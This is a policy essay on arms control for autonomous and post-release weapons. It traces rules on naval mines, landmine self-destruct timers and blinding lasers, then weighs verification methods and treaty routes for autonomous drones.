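Since 1907, governments have made binding rules for weapons that act after release, and armies have followed some of these rules fairly well. This record gives little hope for a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons, but more for narrow rules about how a weapon must stop. Such rules would also do the most for the troops who launch the weapon.

### Drifting mines and stray torpedoes

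In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, naval mines heavily damaged both fleets, and they kept damaging merchant ships after the war. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the dominant naval powers then wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, but emerging navies wanted to keep them for blockades and for slowing pursuers. The compromise was *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Under Article 1, an unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the minelayer loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless once it breaks loose, and the Convention bans torpedoes that "do not become harmless when they have missed their mark".

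The one-hour limit gave a warship time to drop mines behind it and escape, while still giving neutral ships some protection. It also protected the navy that laid the mines, because a drifting mine can sink that navy's own ships. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) lists a broader principle behind such rules, that a warring state must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. A drone with a fuse timer or a link for stopping it remotely would meet that standard.

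The Convention was easy to escape. Under Article 7, it applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, counts just 28 ratifications. Russia never joined, so the Convention did not strictly apply in the First World War, nor has it strictly applied in any war since. Countries whose mines fell short of the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", without a deadline. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, considered the mining campaigns of both world wars ample proof that the controls were insufficient.

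The torpedo rule was probably the easiest to keep, because navies had their own reasons to make torpedoes sink at the end of their run. A live torpedo left floating after a miss endangers the fleet that fired it, and the enemy may recover and study it. But the rule would not have saved the submarine Tang, because its torpedo was still running when it circled back.

Drifting mines are still a problem. In March 2022 an explosion sank the Estonian cargo ship Helt near Odesa, and that September another damaged a Romanian minesweeper close to Romania's coast. Loose mines allegedly caused both explosions. Russia and Ukraine blame each other, and Plotnikov could not establish whose mines they were or whether they had any disarming mechanism.

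In 2026 Iran apparently lost track of some of its own mines. The New Indian Express' *Iran unable to locate all Strait of Hormuz mines, restricting shipping* reports that small boats had laid them haphazardly in March, and that Iran could neither find them all nor remove them, which was one reason it could not let more ships through. The Indian Express' *Iran 'unable to locate' some mines in Strait of Hormuz* adds that some may have drifted. The first report relies on American officials who spoke to the New York Times. They worked for Iran's enemy, but their account is plausible, and it describes mines that limited Iran's own choices because nobody could switch them off.

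Iran has also benefited from the uncertainty. On 27 August the American commander in the region announced that his forces had cleared the recognised shipping lanes (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). A week later Iran claimed to have laid more mines (Anadolu Agency, *Iran claims new naval mines laid in Strait of Hormuz*). By November it was announcing daily that ships had hit mines, claims that naval experts doubted (Stickings and Watkins 2026, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*). The 1907 Convention requires states to announce the danger zones when they stop watching their mines, but a state that benefits from fear of its mines has little reason to be precise about where they are.

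Even so, many lawyers now consider the Convention's main rules binding on every country through custom, and Plotnikov found no military manual that excludes modern mines from them. He thinks some of the rules could extend to sea drones that use AI to pick out enemy warships.

That extension would need care. Participants in the Chatham House workshop thought that a mine able to tell lawful targets from others need not become inactive when it breaks loose. An army could use the same argument to leave the timer off a drone with recognition software, but the timer would be needed if the software mistook a friendly ship for an enemy one.

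### The timer rule for landmines

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) replaced general wording with numerical limits for scattered anti-personnel mines. At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Two fairly ordinary devices can meet the demanding second limit if they fail independently, because a self-destruct mechanism that fails 10% of the time and a backup that fails 1% of the time would both fail in only one mine in 1,000.

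The drafters made the rule easier to accept by leaving gaps. Mines that soldiers place by hand don't need timers if they are inside a fenced, marked and guarded area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Countries could also delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United Nations lists 106 parties to the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China.

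There are no good public figures on how well the parties have complied. The United States wanted an effective way to verify compliance, but the final text only requires the parties to consult each other, meet every year and submit reports.

The best field evidence predates the protocol and comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 implied that about a dozen would fail to self-destruct, but Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that a contractor had found well over a thousand such duds in one sector of Kuwait. That is only a percent or two of the total, although the contractor cleared just part of the battlefield. The mechanisms apparently removed most of the danger but failed much more often than the Pentagon believed. The auditors also found that some American commanders had been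 reluctant to use mines for fear of killing their own troops.

### Why the laser ban held and the landmine ban cracked

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the ban, and no army is publicly known to have used such a weapon in battle on any scale. The ICRC credits the ban's timing, since it came before the weapons were in wide use.

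Timing probably helped the ban on blinding lasers, but the ban also took little away from armies. They could still stop enemy soldiers with bullets and shells, and rangefinders and other military lasers remained legal even if they sometimes blinded someone by accident. A ban on autonomous weapons would have neither advantage. The ICRC itself describes these weapons as already here and spreading fast, and in Ukraine, software that steers a drone through jamming can determine whether an attack succeeds.

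The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty went further by prohibiting all anti-personnel mines, with or without timers. More than 160 countries joined, and they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, the five European Union members that border Russia, gave formal notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that Russia was not bound by it and that mines would slow an invasion. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. A country at war remains bound until the fighting ends, so Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine had already broken the ban in 2022 by firing scatterable mines into the Russian-held city of Izium.

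This is the best evidence for the view that a ban restrains only those with scruples. Countries kept the promise for a quarter of a century while they felt safe, but several dropped it when they expected to need the weapon. A ban on drones that target people would face the same pressure, probably sooner.

The timer rule has fared better. None of the five countries is known to have left the 1996 protocol, so its limits on scattered mines still bind them. Their generals can use mines to slow an invader and still want those mines to stop working before their own infantry counterattacks over the same ground.

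### What an inspector could check

Inspectors can count landmines, and a government can blow up its stockpile in front of witnesses. But a weapon's autonomy may depend on its software. If an inspector found that 1,000 drones all waited for a pilot to choose their targets, the army could install an update that night that let the drones select targets without one, then restore the old version before the next visit. The inspector couldn't tell that anything had changed.

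The difficulty matters most where cheating brings a military advantage. An army might win a battle by secretly keeping a forbidden targeting mode, but secretly removing its fuse timers would mainly endanger its own soldiers. Recall links fall in between, since leaving one out makes a drone harder for the enemy to jam but also harder for its operators to stop.

One answer, proposed by the researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann in 2013, is for an army to keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. A computer would calculate a short code from the record, and the army would send the code to an international agency. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. The army could keep the record secret for years and still prove, after a disputed attack, that it had not altered it.

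The code can't prove that the original record was true, or that the army recorded every attack. If an army launches 500 drones and files 480 codes, the other 20 may have crashed, lost their links or attacked in a forbidden mode. A cheap drone that has no link when it destroys itself leaves no recording of its last seconds. Even so, the records would greatly help investigators of friendly fire. None of the recorders was working when a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant White in 2003, and an army could fix that without a treaty.

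Inspectors could also watch trials with friendly vehicles on the range, then compare a code computed from the approved software with one computed from the software in drones at the front. They would have to read the memory chip directly, because altered software could be written to report the right code. Secrecy is a larger obstacle, because test results reveal which shapes a drone attacks and when it fails, which is what an enemy would need to know to turn it against its owner. Türkiye refused in Geneva to accept any duty to share source code or training data, and other arms makers would probably do the same. Allies have more reason to share, since their pilots fly past each other's missile batteries. But units that update their drones every few weeks would soon be using software that no inspector had seen.

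Limits on visible features are the most practical of these ideas. An inspector can measure a battery, count warheads, look for a receiver that could pick up a stop command, and test a separate fuse timer. Such limits restrict how far a drone can go and how long it can stay dangerous, although the checks don't establish whether it is autonomous.

Timers are also easy to check. If an inspector tests 29 timers chosen at random and none fails, the failure rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. Showing directly that no more than one weapon in 1,000 stays live would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Testing the timer and the backup separately takes far fewer. If 29 timers and 299 backups all pass, their failure rates are below 10% and 1%, which multiply to one in 1,000. This works only if the two fail independently, so the inspector should check that they don't share a battery or a circuit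 board.

An army could still swap in larger batteries after the inspector left, or fit a receiver and program the drone to ignore stop commands. The batteries could be found in wreckage, but the programming would be hard to detect, which is a reason to wire the receiver directly to the fuse.

### Four ways to make an agreement

The experts' group in Geneva now has until 2028 to write an instrument. Its legal status is still undecided. Governments that don't want to wait, or that expect the group to fail, have other options.

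| Route | Would the main developers join? | Would it address harm to a weapon's own side? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Possibly, if it is weak enough for the United States and Russia to accept | Indirectly, through time limits and deactivation |
| Separate treaty among willing states | The United States, Russia and Israel almost certainly not | It could, but most supporters care chiefly about civilians |
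| Treaty negotiated through the General Assembly | Mostly not, though China might take part | It could, with the same caveat |
| Agreement on incidents and notification among military powers | The most plausible candidates, though none is known to be negotiating one | Only if the drafters add it |

A protocol under the Convention would have the advantage of including the countries that build the weapons. But it would bind only those that ratified it, and ratification can be slow. The United States joined the ban on blinding lasers in 2009, 14 years after states adopted it.

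Article 8 of the Convention offers a way around the deadlock over whether to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots explains that any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference must be held, open also to countries outside the Convention. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, so there may be enough support. But some of those governments might not want to force a conference on the United States and Russia, and the conference would probably face the same demands for consensus when adopting a text. Sweden made a similar proposal for a protocol on naval mines, but *Naval mines* (2017) notes that it attracted little international support.

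A separate treaty would be faster. Canada invited governments to negotiate a landmine ban in October 1996, and 122 countries signed it 14 months later. Like-minded states could write the rules that governments have avoided in the Geneva talks, such as a ban on targeting people, a duty to test weapons around friendly vehicles, or a duty to investigate friendly fire. These rules would help soldiers in the countries that signed, but they would not protect a British pilot approaching an American missile battery unless the United States had also signed.

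Supporters hope that such a treaty would also shame countries outside it. The landmine ban had some effect on the United States, which restricted its use of anti-personnel mines for years without joining. In November 2024, though, it agreed to send Ukraine mines that stop working when their batteries run out. The stigma had weakened, but in that decision, at least, the United States still preferred mines with a limited life.

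The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, but its two best-known recent arms treaties drew different levels of support from major military powers. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, so its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. China joined in 2020, but Russia never did, and the United States signed but later announced that it would not ratify. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also has wide support, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract more major military powers than the nuclear ban and fewer than the Arms Trade Treaty. The Assembly's October vote suggests that Russia, the United States and Israel would stay out, while China, which abstained, is harder to predict.

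### An agreement on incidents

Rivals have sometimes agreed on safety when they could not agree on disarmament. In 1972, after a series of collisions and near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, set rules for signals and safe distances, and required naval officers to meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong. It needed no inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. Dangerous encounters continued but became less common.

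A less famous agreement from 1971, between the United States and the Soviet Union, is closer to the problem of weapons that escape control. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each also promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, though only as it judged necessary. Although they were enemies, they made these formal promises about their own weapons because an accident on one side could have killed people on both.

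In 2021 Michael Horowitz, who later helped revise the Pentagon's directive, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. If an armed drone boat lost its link and drifted towards a rival's destroyer, its owner could broadcast the boat's position, warn that nobody controlled it and say when its battery would run out. The destroyer's captain would be less likely to mistake the approach for an attack, and the owner's own ships nearby would hear the same warning.

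The United States, Russia and China would probably find this agreement the easiest to accept. It takes no weapon away from anyone, and it could be a political commitment, which suits the American preference for non-binding rules. It would work best in peacetime and in a crisis. In war, a navy would hesitate to announce the position of a boat that the enemy could capture, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has officially told other governments where its mines endanger shipping in the Black Sea.

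Such an agreement would not cover friendly fire unless the parties added it, and rivals have good reason to leave it out, since no army wants to tell its enemy that its drones confuse two kinds of truck. Allies could go further by requiring each other to warn within hours of any fault that might make a weapon attack friendly forces, and to report near misses as well as deaths. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, and nobody told the crews in Kuwait. Allies could adopt such a rule without inspectors, an agreed definition of autonomy or Russia's consent.
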